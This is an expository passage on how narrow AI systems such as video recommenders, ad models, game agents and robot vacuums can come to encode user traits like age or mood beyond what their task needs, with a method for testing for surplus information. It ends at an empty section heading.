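# Narrow AI Systems That Learn More About Their Users Than the Task Needs

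## Narrow systems, their tasks and their models of the user

Engineers build and deploy a narrow AI system for a single limited function, such as ranking videos or cleaning floors. Many narrow systems learn from records of how people behave, and these records tend to contain more information about a person than the function needs. Off-task user modelling means that a system holds information about a trait of its user that its stated task does not need. A trait here is any lasting or passing fact about someone, such as their age, their skill at chess, or whether they are in a bad mood tonight. The wider term "user model" covers any information about a user that a system holds internally, whether or not anyone designed it to.

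Short-video apps start each video without a click, so clicks are a poor measure of interest and the platforms rely mainly on how long people watch (Liu, Liu et al., 2026, *Beyond a Scalar*). A ranking model for such a feed takes in facts about the user, the video and the session, and predicts how many seconds the user will watch. Even if the company keeps age out of the inputs, teenagers and pensioners watch different things, and a person who can't sleep at three in the morning may watch differently than they do at lunch. A model could therefore get better at predicting watch time partly because some of its internal numbers have come to track age or mood. Whether a given model has done this has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the fact that it outputs only a number of seconds.

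### Four kinds of system

A recommender picks a few items to show each person from a catalogue far too large to browse. YouTube gives its recommender two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Engineers have to turn goals like these into events they can log. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a ranking model for a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The model predicts whether a person will watch for an effective length of time, watch for long, like the video, or follow its maker. Recommenders use much broader data than the events they predict. YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and survey answers among its main signals, and it also uses the device and the time of day.

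Ad delivery systems choose which advertisement a person sees. On Instagram, advertisers first pick an audience by characteristics such as age, location or interests, and the ads eligible for a given person then enter an auction. Instagram computes a total value for each ad from the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and an "estimated action rate", the likelihood that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website or installing an app. The narrow task is to estimate that likelihood, and the models that do so may draw on a person's activity both on and off Meta's services. Age can therefore affect which ads a person sees through the advertiser's choice of audience, and might also do so less visibly through what the action-rate model has learned from behaviour.

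A game-playing agent chooses moves, and its stated task may be to win, to give a human opponent a good match, or to predict the move a person would make. It observes positions and moves, sometimes with the time taken over each, and usually nothing else about the player. What it learns about players depends heavily on its training. An agent trained only by playing against copies of itself has seen no human play and has had little opportunity to learn how people differ, while one trained on millions of human games has seen the play of beginners and masters and will predict their moves better if it can tell them apart.

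Household robots range from vacuum cleaners to machines that fetch and tidy. A robot vacuum has to cover the floor without getting stuck or falling down the stairs, so it scans the rooms with a laser or a camera and builds a map. The information it gathers is mainly about the home. Facts about the residents have to be inferred from details such as a cot in a bedroom, a floor that is always clear by eight, or a second person who is there at weekends. Evidence of what a robot records about a house does not by itself show what information it holds about the people living there, still less about their psychology.

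### Objectives, representations and embeddings

The training objective is the quantity that training is designed to improve. For a watch-time model, it is roughly the average gap between the seconds predicted and the seconds logged, over many viewings. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink that gap. It keeps any values that lower the error, and the objective usually has no term that penalises values for also revealing something else.

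Between input and output, the model turns what it receives into lists of numbers called representations. A representation of a user or an item is also called an embedding. *Psychology-informed Recommender Systems* (2021), a survey by Lex, Kowald and colleagues, describes an old and still common design that places users and items in the same low-dimensional space and looks there for neighbours. Working systems use hundreds of dimensions, but with only two, a film might sit at (0.9, 0.1) and a user at (0.8, −0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, a fairly high predicted rating. Nobody decides what either dimension stands for. Training adjusts the positions of all the users and films until the results match the known ratings.

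A user's embedding can be read as a mixture. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a study from Amazon, suppose that each person's behaviour combines a few typical patterns, which they call modes. A shopper might be 70 per cent dog lover and 30 per cent new parent. If the system makes the user's embedding **u** by averaging the embeddings of the things the user bought, then approximately

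**u** ≈ *w*₁**d**₁ + *w*₂**d**₂ + … + *w*ₖ**d**ₖ

where **d**ₖ is the average embedding of purchases typical of mode *k*, and *w*ₖ is the share of that mode in the person's behaviour. For plain averages this follows from the assumptions. For neural networks that read a whole sequence of actions it is a conjecture, which the experiments support fairly well. On this picture "new parent" is an ingredient of the vector even though no column carries that name.

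A model can contain information about a trait that nobody put there. No field stores the user's age, for example, but someone who has only the model's internal numbers can guess it better than someone who lacks them. Song and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this clearly in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, using a system outside the four kinds discussed here. They trained an image model to tell male faces from female ones, then trained a second classifier to name the person's race from the first model's last internal layer. The second classifier was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the most common race. Race and gender were almost unrelated in the data. The result also barely changed when every face in the first model's training set belonged to one race, so that model cannot have learned race as a category from its training examples. Features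 that help to separate faces by gender evidently vary with race too. Always guessing the most common race is a low bar, however, because even an untrained network preserves much of the information in the pixels.

Evidence on recommenders themselves is weaker, at least for demographics. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained two film recommenders on a public set of a million ratings, without giving them anyone's age, gender or occupation. They broke the user embeddings into features, had a language model name each feature from the viewing habits of the people who scored high on it, and then searched for demographic groups by typing a description. They measured the probability that a random member of the group ranked above a random non-member, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random. The average over fourteen groups was 0.58 for one recommender and 0.60 for the other. This signal is faint, but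 the search used no demographic labels, and a classifier trained on them might well have found more.

### Collected, inferable, encoded, used

People who say an app "knows" someone's age may mean any of four things, and an argument about one often becomes an argument about another.

The company may have collected the trait, either because someone typed in a date of birth or because the company bought a file that contained it. Evidence of this can be found in sign-up forms, privacy notices, database schemas and the copy of their own data that users can download. Instagram lets advertisers choose audiences by age, which shows that the company holds stated or estimated ages but not what its action-rate model contains.

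The trait may be inferable from the data, whether or not anyone has inferred it. To show this, a researcher needs people whose trait is known from an independent source and a method that predicts the trait from the raw records of people it was not trained on, but not access to the deployed system. Part of the Amazon study provides this kind of evidence. Kozaczuk and colleagues counted the purchases of about 5,000 American shoppers by category and compressed the counts into 128 numbers per person. They then used these numbers to search for people who had reported in a survey that they had recently had a child or moved house. On average over the two events, the top of the ranking held 5.3 times as many such people as a random draw would. Because the 128 numbers are little more than a summary of each person's purchases, the result mostly shows that these events can be inferred from purchases.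 The researchers left out other events, such as divorce and a change of job, because too few people reported them or because they did not affect the categories people bought, so the figure does not apply to life events in general.

Saying that a model encodes a trait is a stronger claim than saying the trait is inferable. It means that someone can predict the trait from the model's representation better than a fair baseline allows. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the trait from the representation. The baseline is the score reached without the trained model's knowledge, for example by guessing the most common answer or by probing an untrained model. Without the untrained-model baseline, a tester can easily mistake an inferable trait for an encoded one, because the information may simply have passed through from the input. A model can also encode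 traits that the company never collected. For example, *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) reports that embeddings built from film ratings alone were associated with users' gender and age.

Finally, the model may use the trait, which means that changing the encoded trait inside the model changes what the system does. Even an accurate probe cannot show this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, and it also applies to narrow systems. A probe establishes a correlation, and something else in the model may drive both the numbers the probe reads and the output. In a video ranker, the hour of the day could produce numbers that look like tiredness and could separately push long videos down the list. Only an intervention, in which someone deliberately changes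 the internal numbers and observes the output, can tell these cases apart, and its result holds only for the conditions tested.

A probe's success or failure in reading a trait from a system does not show whether the system uses that trait. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes experiments on vision models that count objects. In parts of the final layer, a probe could read the count well, but replacing the values there with others did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the values did change the answer, although probes there recovered little of the count.

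Comparing a model's outputs across groups of users is informative, but it doesn't directly measure what the model represents internally about them. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) trained film recommenders to hide gender and age to varying degrees. They then tried to predict each user's group, once from the model's representation and once from its list of forty recommended films. When the score for predictions from the representation had fallen to about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, the score for predictions from the list was already close to 0.5. The representations still contained information about users' groups that was barely detectable in the lists. The researchers acknowledge that a better classifier might have found more in the lists, and that the recommendations might differ between groups below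 the fortieth place.

Unequal output alone does not prove that a system has learned who its users are. The simplest comparison system used by Vassøy and colleagues has no learned user model and recommends the most popular items that a person has not already seen. On artificial data, they found that its lists still differed between demographic groups, because the groups had already seen different things.

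### Kinds of trait

Traits differ in how closely they relate to the behaviour a system observes and in how claims about them can be checked. Demographic traits such as age, gender and occupation are the easiest to study, since people can report them once and the answer stays accurate for a while. This is probably why so much of the evidence on recommenders concerns them. In many games, a rating computed from past results also provides a good external measure of skill. Habits, such as when someone is at home or how often they buy coffee, can be read almost directly from the logs. A system may need some of them for its task, but deciding what a task needs is a separate problem.

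Personality means lasting tendencies of thought and feeling, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires. Lex and colleagues list one public dataset that pairs personality information with film ratings, so tests are possible, but few platforms have questionnaire answers from their users. Passing mental states such as mood, fatigue or distress are even harder to test for, because they can change within the hour. A tester needs a measurement from the moment the system made its representation, and a label collected a week later is nearly useless.

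A result for one kind of trait is weak evidence about another. A recommender that encodes gender weakly might encode low mood strongly, or not at all. Some facts also involve several kinds of trait at once. Becoming a parent changes a person's household, their habits and quite possibly their sleep, so a system that seems to have detected exhaustion may instead have detected that the person buys nappies.

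### Designed and unasked user models

Engineers build some user models deliberately. Lex and colleagues review two decades of recommenders that draw on psychology and sort them into three families: those inspired by theories of cognition, those that consider the user's personality, and those that consider the user's emotions. Some early work of this kind started from the idea that the first few items in a list affect the user's mood, which then affects how they see the later ones.

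YouTube currently uses a machine-learning model on a very large scale to estimate whether users are over or under 18, regardless of the birth date on the account. YouTube says the signals include the kinds of video a person searches for, the categories they have watched and the age of the account. If the model classifies someone as under 18, YouTube automatically applies its protections for teenagers. The model has a stated purpose, and its output can be checked against users' actual ages. Its existence doesn't show whether the separate system that ranks videos also encodes age.

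A user model that nobody asked for is a by-product of training. It has no name or specification, and people learn of it only if they test for it. The way companies build these systems has made such by-products harder to rule out by inspection. An inspector can at least read through a list of hand-made features and ask about the suspicious ones, but a learned representation has no such list. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) describes how the company's ad models had depended on thousands of hand-designed signals, and how its engineers moved to learning representations directly from what users do. Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) lists continued reliance on hand-made features among the drawbacks of hybrid designs.

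The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Engineers at an ad company intend their model to learn about users in general, because it uses what it learns to predict what they will do, but they may never have intended it to learn that a particular user is pregnant. Intentions can also change after training. The method in the Amazon study lets someone type "new parents" and get a ranked list from embeddings that nobody built for that search. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a privacy risk, because the method makes sensitive inferences easier for anyone who holds the embeddings and some example histories. They add that once the features have names, an operator can look for the sensitive ones and remove them.

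## Why training on one task can teach a system about people

A model can come to encode a user's trait because the trait helps with its task, or because features that help with the task are correlated with the trait. A description of the task gives a tester a fair idea of which traits to look for in the first case, but almost none in the second.

A model trained only to predict whether people will finish videos can also learn to estimate how tired they are. Suppose that half of an app's viewers tonight are tired, that tired viewers finish a long video 20 per cent of the time, and that alert viewers finish it 60 per cent of the time. A model that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 40 per cent for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.24. Telling them apart would cut the error to 0.20. The logs don't record tiredness, but abandoned videos are evidence of it. By Bayes'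 rule, someone who has just abandoned a long video is tired with probability (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two thirds, and the best forecast for their next long video falls to 33 per cent. After two abandoned videos, the probability is 80 per cent and the forecast is 28 per cent. Training pushes the model towards these forecasts, which depend on what amounts to an estimate of tiredness.

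That quantity may not be tiredness specifically. A lasting dislike of long videos would produce the same pattern in these logs, and training would not separate the two unless they differed elsewhere in the data.

There is good evidence that networks compute estimates of this kind, at least on artificial data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol from a source that moved between hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains that the hidden state of such a source contains everything in the past that bears on the next symbol. An ideal predictor therefore keeps a running probability for each state. For a source with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues could calculate these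 probabilities exactly and compare them with the network's 64 internal numbers. A simple linear map recovered the probabilities well from those numbers. The match improved gradually over training, and it vanished when the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which sequence.

The same researchers also used a source for which an ideal predictor can be in 36 different states of belief, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The distinctions could be read only from all the layers together, not from the last layer alone. For the same reason, a tester who probes only the last layer of a recommender that reads sequences of clicks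 could miss a trait. Applying this result to people is an inference, though a modest one, since many recommenders train on almost the same problem.

### Traits that come along with the task

Song and Shmatikov named the other route "overlearning", in which a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise things outside it. They ran seven tests, each on a different dataset, including the one that recovered race from a gender classifier. The table gives their results for ordinary models, before any attempt to censor the attribute. Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

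| Data | Task | Attribute read | Cramér's V | Commonest answer (% right) | From the representation (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Is a mortality index above zero? | Age, in nine bands | 0.149 | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| Faces | Gender | Race | 0.035 | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Faces of 500 named people | Gender | Identity | 0.044 | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Photographs of places | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 0.052 | 1.4 | 31.0 |
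| Tweets | Author's age | Author's identity | 0.134 | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author's identity | 0.033 | 15.9 | 33.1 |
| Photo albums | Identity of a face | Are two faces from one photo? | not given | 68.5 | 88.0 |

For three of the datasets, the attribute determines the answer to the task, even though the low values of V suggest that the two are almost unrelated. A named person in the photographs has one gender, a tweeter has one age group and a kitchen is always indoors, so V should equal 1 on the usual definition. The published values for named faces and scenes are close to √(1/499) and √(1/364), which is what the formula gives if one divides by one less than the larger number of categories, instead of one less than the smaller. Since each tweeter has one age group, the age classifier could have lowered its training error by recognising authors. Its result is impressive,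 but it may be an example of a system learning a trait that is useful for its task.

The race result is easier to interpret because knowing race cannot have helped classifiers trained on faces of a single race. Song and Shmatikov could still predict race from these classifiers with 60.8 to 62.0 per cent accuracy.

To explain this, they compared a gender classifier with a model trained to recognise the sensitive attribute, and found that the lower layers of both learned very similar features very early in training. They conjecture that complex data leads a network to learn more general features than its objective requires. In support of this, they found that a gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people's faces moved further from its random starting weights than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

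General features also make a model easy to repurpose. Song and Shmatikov retrained their models to predict the sensitive attribute, using 2 to 10 per cent as much data as the original training, and compared them with models trained from scratch on the same small samples. Starting from the age classifier raised accuracy at identifying a tweet's author by 7 to 13 percentage points, and starting from the gender classifier raised accuracy at identifying a face by 7 to 15 points. They write that the reused models always did better, but in their results for health records, the reused model did worse at three of five sample sizes and barely better at the other two.

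A trait that can be read from a trained model with accuracy well above chance, as all those in the table can, may have been easier to read before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed networks before and after training, using images whose shape, texture and colour they controlled. In one set, each image showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. They could read both letters from an upper layer of an untrained network with over 60 per cent accuracy, where chance was 4.3 per cent. Training made the feature needed for the task easier to read and the others harder, though the others stayed above chance. Even a feature correlated with the right answer usually became no easier to read unless it matched the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

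The choice of model matters too. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports tests of five brain-scan models, none trained to recognise sex. On the same set of scans, a classifier using their representations identified sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) of 0.68 to 0.91, depending on the model, where chance is 0.5.

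### When an agent learns about its partner

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that, unlike a classifier, acts alongside others. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward only for the soup they serve. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It was neither designed to represent its partner nor directly rewarded for doing so. The partners were simulated, so the experiment was not about people or psychology. They differed in one trait, speed, which was set by how many time steps they had to wait between actions when preparing ingredients and how many when serving.

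The researchers drew each partner's two waiting times independently from a list of values from 1 to 9 steps for training, and used a partly different list for testing. The agent could not see these times, but at every step it could decide which of the two jobs the partner should do. Giving a partner the job it does faster produces more soup, so the agent's best choice depends on the partner's speeds.

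The researchers then trained linear probes to read the speeds from the agent's memory, across five kitchens and 46 partners. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected for an agent that has just met its partner. Accuracy rose as the episode went on, most for the agent described above, less for an agent trained with only one partner, and least for an agent that had trained with the full range of partners but could not assign their jobs.

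Oddly, the single-partner agent did better than the one without control, even though it had never needed to tell partners apart. Some of what the probes picked up was probably the partner's visible movement passing through the agent's memory, much as image features pass through an untrained network. The differences between the three agents' scores are therefore better evidence of learning than the scores themselves. The probes were also trained and tested on the same 46 partners, with only the random seeds changed, so they may have learned to recognise particular partners.

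The agent's behaviour fits the probe results. It produced more soup than the single-partner agent or an agent with no memory, and its partners spent more of their time on the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reversed the division of labour and production recovered. The agent therefore probably used what it encoded. Transplanting memories between episodes would come closer to an intervention, but Mon-Williams and colleagues leave that to future work.

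In another experiment, the agent could see only its own square. The partners only prepared ingredients, so there were no jobs to assign, but they differed in how often they acted at random. An agent trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. An agent can evidently adapt to its partner without controlling the partner's job. It may be enough that the agent's best action depends on who the partner is.

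When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned a strategy that did not depend on the partner. They also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results describe what successful agents contain but do not show how often training produces it.

The layout of the task also affects whether an agent benefits from knowing about its partner. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) grouped partners by the responses that work best against them. In one Overcooked kitchen, all partners fell into a single group, because an agent that could watch its partner could respond well without knowing anything in advance. Another kitchen had two groups, or six when the cooking pot blocked the view. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) found a similar pattern when they deliberately built in a predictor of the opponent's destination.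 The predictor helped in foggy mazes with scattered food, but its advantage disappeared where food was plentiful. In well-trained agents, it also gave no advantage against an opponent that simply chased the agent.

### What the world-model theorems require

A more general argument would be that any capable agent must contain a model of its environment, and that users are part of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that can seem to support this. Its premises are quite demanding. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities of what follows each action never change, and the agent sees the state in full. The agent has at least two actions and chooses without randomness. It accepts goals made of up to *n* steps in order, including goals that offer a choice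 between several such sequences, and for every one of them its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. The bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

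The proof gives the agent a kind of bet. The agent can begin with one action and succeed if a certain transition happens at most *k* times in a fixed number of attempts, or begin with another action and succeed if it happens more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed. By raising *k* until the first action changes, an observer can estimate the transition's probability implied by the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if that agent is optimal. They add that the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

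*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, provided *δ* is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. For agents that do not randomise, goals offering two alternatives are enough. The goals must still refer to the true state of the world, because an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if agents are penalised for taking time.

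A typical recommender does not meet these premises. The theorem depends on an agent's competence at many goals, but a recommender serves one fixed objective. A model that scores the next video by expected watch time is closer to the agent that pursues immediate outcomes. People's tastes drift, so the probabilities change, and someone who deletes the app may never return, so some states are unreachable from others. The 2026 extension doesn't make the argument apply to recommenders either, because their objective consists of logged events such as clicks and seconds watched, not the viewer's state of mind.

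A household robot that accepts many different multi-step chores comes closer. Even there, the theorem would imply only a model of the consequences of the robot's actions. That model would include residents only to the extent that their whereabouts and reactions were part of the state, which is much less than a model of their personalities.

These points show only that the theorem does not settle whether narrow systems have user models. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained to predict just the next symbol still encoded estimates of the hidden state, and a chess model trained only to predict the next move can encode a player's skill.

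### Where to look first

A tester should begin with traits that change the best output. If two users with the same recent history differ only in age but should get different recommendations, training favors encoding age, to the extent that the rest of the data reveals it. The Overcooked results show this for the speed of simulated partners. For recommenders and ad systems, it is a well-founded conjecture. A system may also encode a trait that does not change the best output, along with other features it learns.

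Influence over the other party mattered in Overcooked too, where the agent that could not assign jobs encoded less about its partners. Recommenders influence what people see all day, but this may not lead them to encode much about their users. Many learn to predict logged events one at a time, so their effect on the person never enters the error that training reduces. Systems trained on what users do over the following days are better candidates for encoding a great deal about them, though this is conjecture. Whether such systems also gain by changing what users want is a separate question.

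Variety in the training data has better support. Agents trained with many partners encoded more than agents trained with one, and the comparison of 50 with 500 faces is less direct evidence of the same effect. A feed with millions of users has plenty of variety, but a robot vacuum trained only in empty simulated rooms gets none of the relevant kind. Systems also need some way to gather evidence about a person. Agents in Overcooked needed memory for this, but a recommender doesn't if it receives the user's last few hundred actions with every request.

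The evidence about long horizons comes from a theorem about general agents and from experiments by Richens and colleagues in an artificial world of 20 states. In the experiments, agents that could handle longer goals yielded more accurate models of that world. None of these studies varied the horizon of a narrow system and measured what it encoded about users, so the claim that longer horizons favour user modelling is a conjecture for narrow systems.

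Spare capacity is the weakest of the common explanations, which holds that a network larger than its task requires has room to learn by-products. Song and Shmatikov tied overlearning to the complexity of the data, and Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of layer width as an open question. Small models can also learn by-products, since the Overcooked agent's memory held only 128 numbers.

How hard a trait is to extract from the raw input may be a better clue to whether the system uses it. In another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, networks came to rely more on an easy feature that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time than on a harder one that gave it 90 per cent of the time. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could read the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. If user traits behave similarly, which is untested,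 habits that are easy to extract from the logs will often be readable whether or not the system uses them. Mood or personality, which a model would have to infer from many weak signals, would be much less likely to be readable unless the system used it, so finding either would be a stronger reason to suspect that it does.

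## Deciding what the task needs

To show that a system holds more information about its users than its task needs, a tester has to define the task and say how much worse the system may do it without that information. The tester should put both in writing before running any test, because once the results are in, it is too easy to choose the definition that gives the verdict the tester wanted.

### Three things to write down

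The first step is to state the task as an output and a measure of performance, such as "predict how many stars this user would give each film, with the smallest average error". Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach for recommenders in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*. They wanted a workable meaning for data minimisation, the legal principle that limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires. A phrase like "improving user experience" specifies neither an output nor a measure, and they note that such phrases are generally too vague to count as a purpose in European law.

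The choice of performance measure alone can decide how much user data a task needs. In one experiment, a film recommender saw a single randomly chosen rating from each test user instead of the whole record. Its typical error in predicting stars rose from 0.818 to 0.876, but its score for putting the best ten films in the right order stayed at 0.793, so by that measure it needed almost none of the test users' ratings.

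The next step is to list the traits of concern. Each trait needs a definition and a source of labels, such as a questionnaire that people answer on the day of the test.

Finally, what the task needs depends on how much loss of performance the deployer will accept. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, cut users' histories as far as they could while each person's recommendations kept a set share of their original quality. With a strong linear recommender and data from Netflix, keeping 98 per cent of the quality required 49 per cent of the history, and keeping all of the quality required 98.5 per cent. The second figure is so high partly because quality was measured against the recommender's own ranking from the full history, so keeping all of it meant reproducing the top of that ranking exactly. Still, accepting a two per cent loss of quality halved the "necessary"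 data, and the data cannot determine whether that loss is acceptable.

### Sufficient, minimal and surplus

*X* is everything the system receives about a user, *Z* is its representation, *Y* is the correct answer to the task, and *S* is the trait. *Y* is what the user really does, such as the rating they give, not the model's guess.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A trait with two equally common values carries one bit of uncertainty, written *H*(*S*) = 1. Suppose that seeing *Z* always leaves an observer 90 per cent sure of the value. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between *S* and *Z* is the reduction:

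*I*(*S*; *Z*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *Z*) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The mutual information *I*(*S*; *Z*) is zero when *Z* contains no information about the trait. Doing the same subtraction for someone who already knows *Y* gives the conditional mutual information *I*(*S*; *Z* | *Y*).

A representation *Z* is sufficient for the task if it keeps everything in the input *X* that bears on the answer *Y*, so that *I*(*Z*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation holds less information about the input. A nuisance is something that affects the input but is unrelated to the answer. Achille and Soatto (2017) proved in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that the information a sufficient representation holds about a nuisance *N* is at most *I*(*Z*; *X*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*). Removing excess information about the input therefore also removes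 information about nuisances.

Most user traits are not nuisances in this strict sense, because age and mood are at least slightly related to what people watch. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) therefore uses *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) as its measure of excess, which counts only what the representation holds about the input beyond what the answer would reveal. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, apply the same idea to traits. Anyone who uses a service has to let it learn the answer, and with it whatever an observer could guess from the answer. They call this the fundamental leakage of the task. The surplus for a trait is then

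log₂ ( best accuracy at guessing *S* from *Z* and *Y* ÷ best accuracy at guessing *S* from *Y* alone )

Stadler and colleagues proved that, for most tasks involving people, a useful representation can't have a surplus of zero for every conceivable trait. If the input never makes any answer certain or impossible, a representation that keeps the surplus at or below *γ* for every trait can carry at most *γ* bits about the task. The exception is a task whose answer is certain given the input, which is rare when the task is to predict human behaviour. But the theorem covers the worst possible trait, which may be some odd function of the data that nobody cares about. It doesn't show that age or mood has to leak, so the tester needs a list of specific traits to check.

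### The test

A trait is surplus if someone can infer it more accurately from the representation than from the correct answers alone, and if removing it reduces performance by less than the deployer agreed to lose.

The first check can use a method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*. It trains one probe on the baseline *Y* with zeros in place of the representation *Z*, trains a second on *Y* and *Z* together, and subtracts the first score from the second to measure what *Z* adds. They used it on language models, with word identity as the baseline. They explain that comparing a probe trained on *Z* alone with one trained on *Y* alone can mislead, because *Z* might hold only the part of a trait that *Y* lacks and then score below *Y* while still adding to it.

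A tester can't just compute mutual information, because an encrypted document and its plain version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, even though a reader can use only the plain version. The tester needs to measure what a given kind of probe can extract, so the written standard should also specify the kind of probe.

*Y* is hard to define for recommenders. One rating reveals very little about a person, but all the ratings they will ever give may reveal a great deal, so defining *Y* broadly enough makes nearly any trait look like fundamental leakage. A reasonable choice for *Y* is the set of answers the deployer uses to judge the system, over the period it judges.

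The second check also has pitfalls, because its result can depend on how much loss of accuracy is considered acceptable. Song and Shmatikov, for example, tried to remove the unwanted attributes they had found. After one attempt, their classifier for indoor and outdoor photographs fell from 91.4 to 89.8 per cent accuracy, while accuracy at naming the type of scene from its representation fell from 31.0 to 2.3 per cent, barely better than guessing. This attempt shows that the type of scene was surplus if the agreed limit is a loss of two percentage points, but not if it is one.

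Their attempt to remove authors' identities from a tweet classifier had a different result. Accuracy on the task fell from 76.2 to 58.0 per cent, yet identity was nearly as readable as before (34.3 per cent, down from 38.5). The test doesn't show whether the classifier needed information about who wrote each tweet, because the removal damaged the model without removing much of that information.

Removing a trait can also remove information the task needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares two ways of erasing a trait from the embeddings of large pre-trained models. The first erases everything a linear probe could read about the trait, while the second keeps whatever follows from the task's answer. For linear classifiers, the second method's loss of usefulness was 76 per cent smaller (0.042 rather than 0.176), and the trait was about equally readable under both methods among cases with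 the same answer. A tester who used the first method could easily conclude that the task needs a trait when it doesn't. Neither method stopped nonlinear probes from reading the trait, so the check that removal worked should include one.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A film service wants to know whether its recommender holds more information than it needs about which subscribers are sleeping badly. It states the task as "recommend films the user will rate highly" and measures performance by the share of watched recommendations that earn four stars or more. It will accept a relative fall of 1 per cent in that share.

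Four thousand volunteers fill in a sleep questionnaire on the day the system computes their embeddings. Half of them are sleeping badly, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. The tester trains probes on 3,000 volunteers and tests them on the other 1,000. A probe is right 54 per cent of the time when given only the volunteers' ratings, and 71 per cent when given the embedding as well. By the formula above, the surplus is log₂(0.71 / 0.54), or about 0.39. Adding an embedding from an untrained copy of the recommender instead raises the score only to 58 per cent, so most of the difference comes from training.

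The tester then removes the trait, and the second probe drops to 55 per cent, which suggests that the removal worked. The share of recommendations rated four stars or more falls from 62.0 to 61.6 per cent, a relative loss of 0.6 per cent with a margin of error of 0.3 points. Even the top of that range is below the limit, so the recommender holds surplus information about sleep.

Now the company restates the task as "maximise viewing time", keeps the limit of 1 per cent, and compares the same two versions of the recommender by minutes watched per evening.

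| Invented figures | Films rated highly | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep read from the answers alone (% right) | 54 | 63 |
| Sleep read from answers and embedding (% right) | 71 | 73 |
| The same, after removal (% right) | 55 | 64 |
| Performance before removal | 62.0% | 80.0 minutes |
| Performance after removal | 61.6% | 76.8 minutes |
| Relative loss | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Verdict at a 1% limit | surplus | needed |

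Both columns use the same users, recommender and removal. People who can't sleep let a series play on at two in the morning without liking it more than others do, so knowing about their sleep helps much more in predicting minutes watched than in predicting ratings. Minutes watched also reveal more about sleep than ratings do, so more of the trait counts as fundamental leakage when the task is to predict minutes.

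The first verdict is also not very robust, because with a limit of 0.5 per cent the service could not have classified the trait as surplus under either task.

### Who states the task

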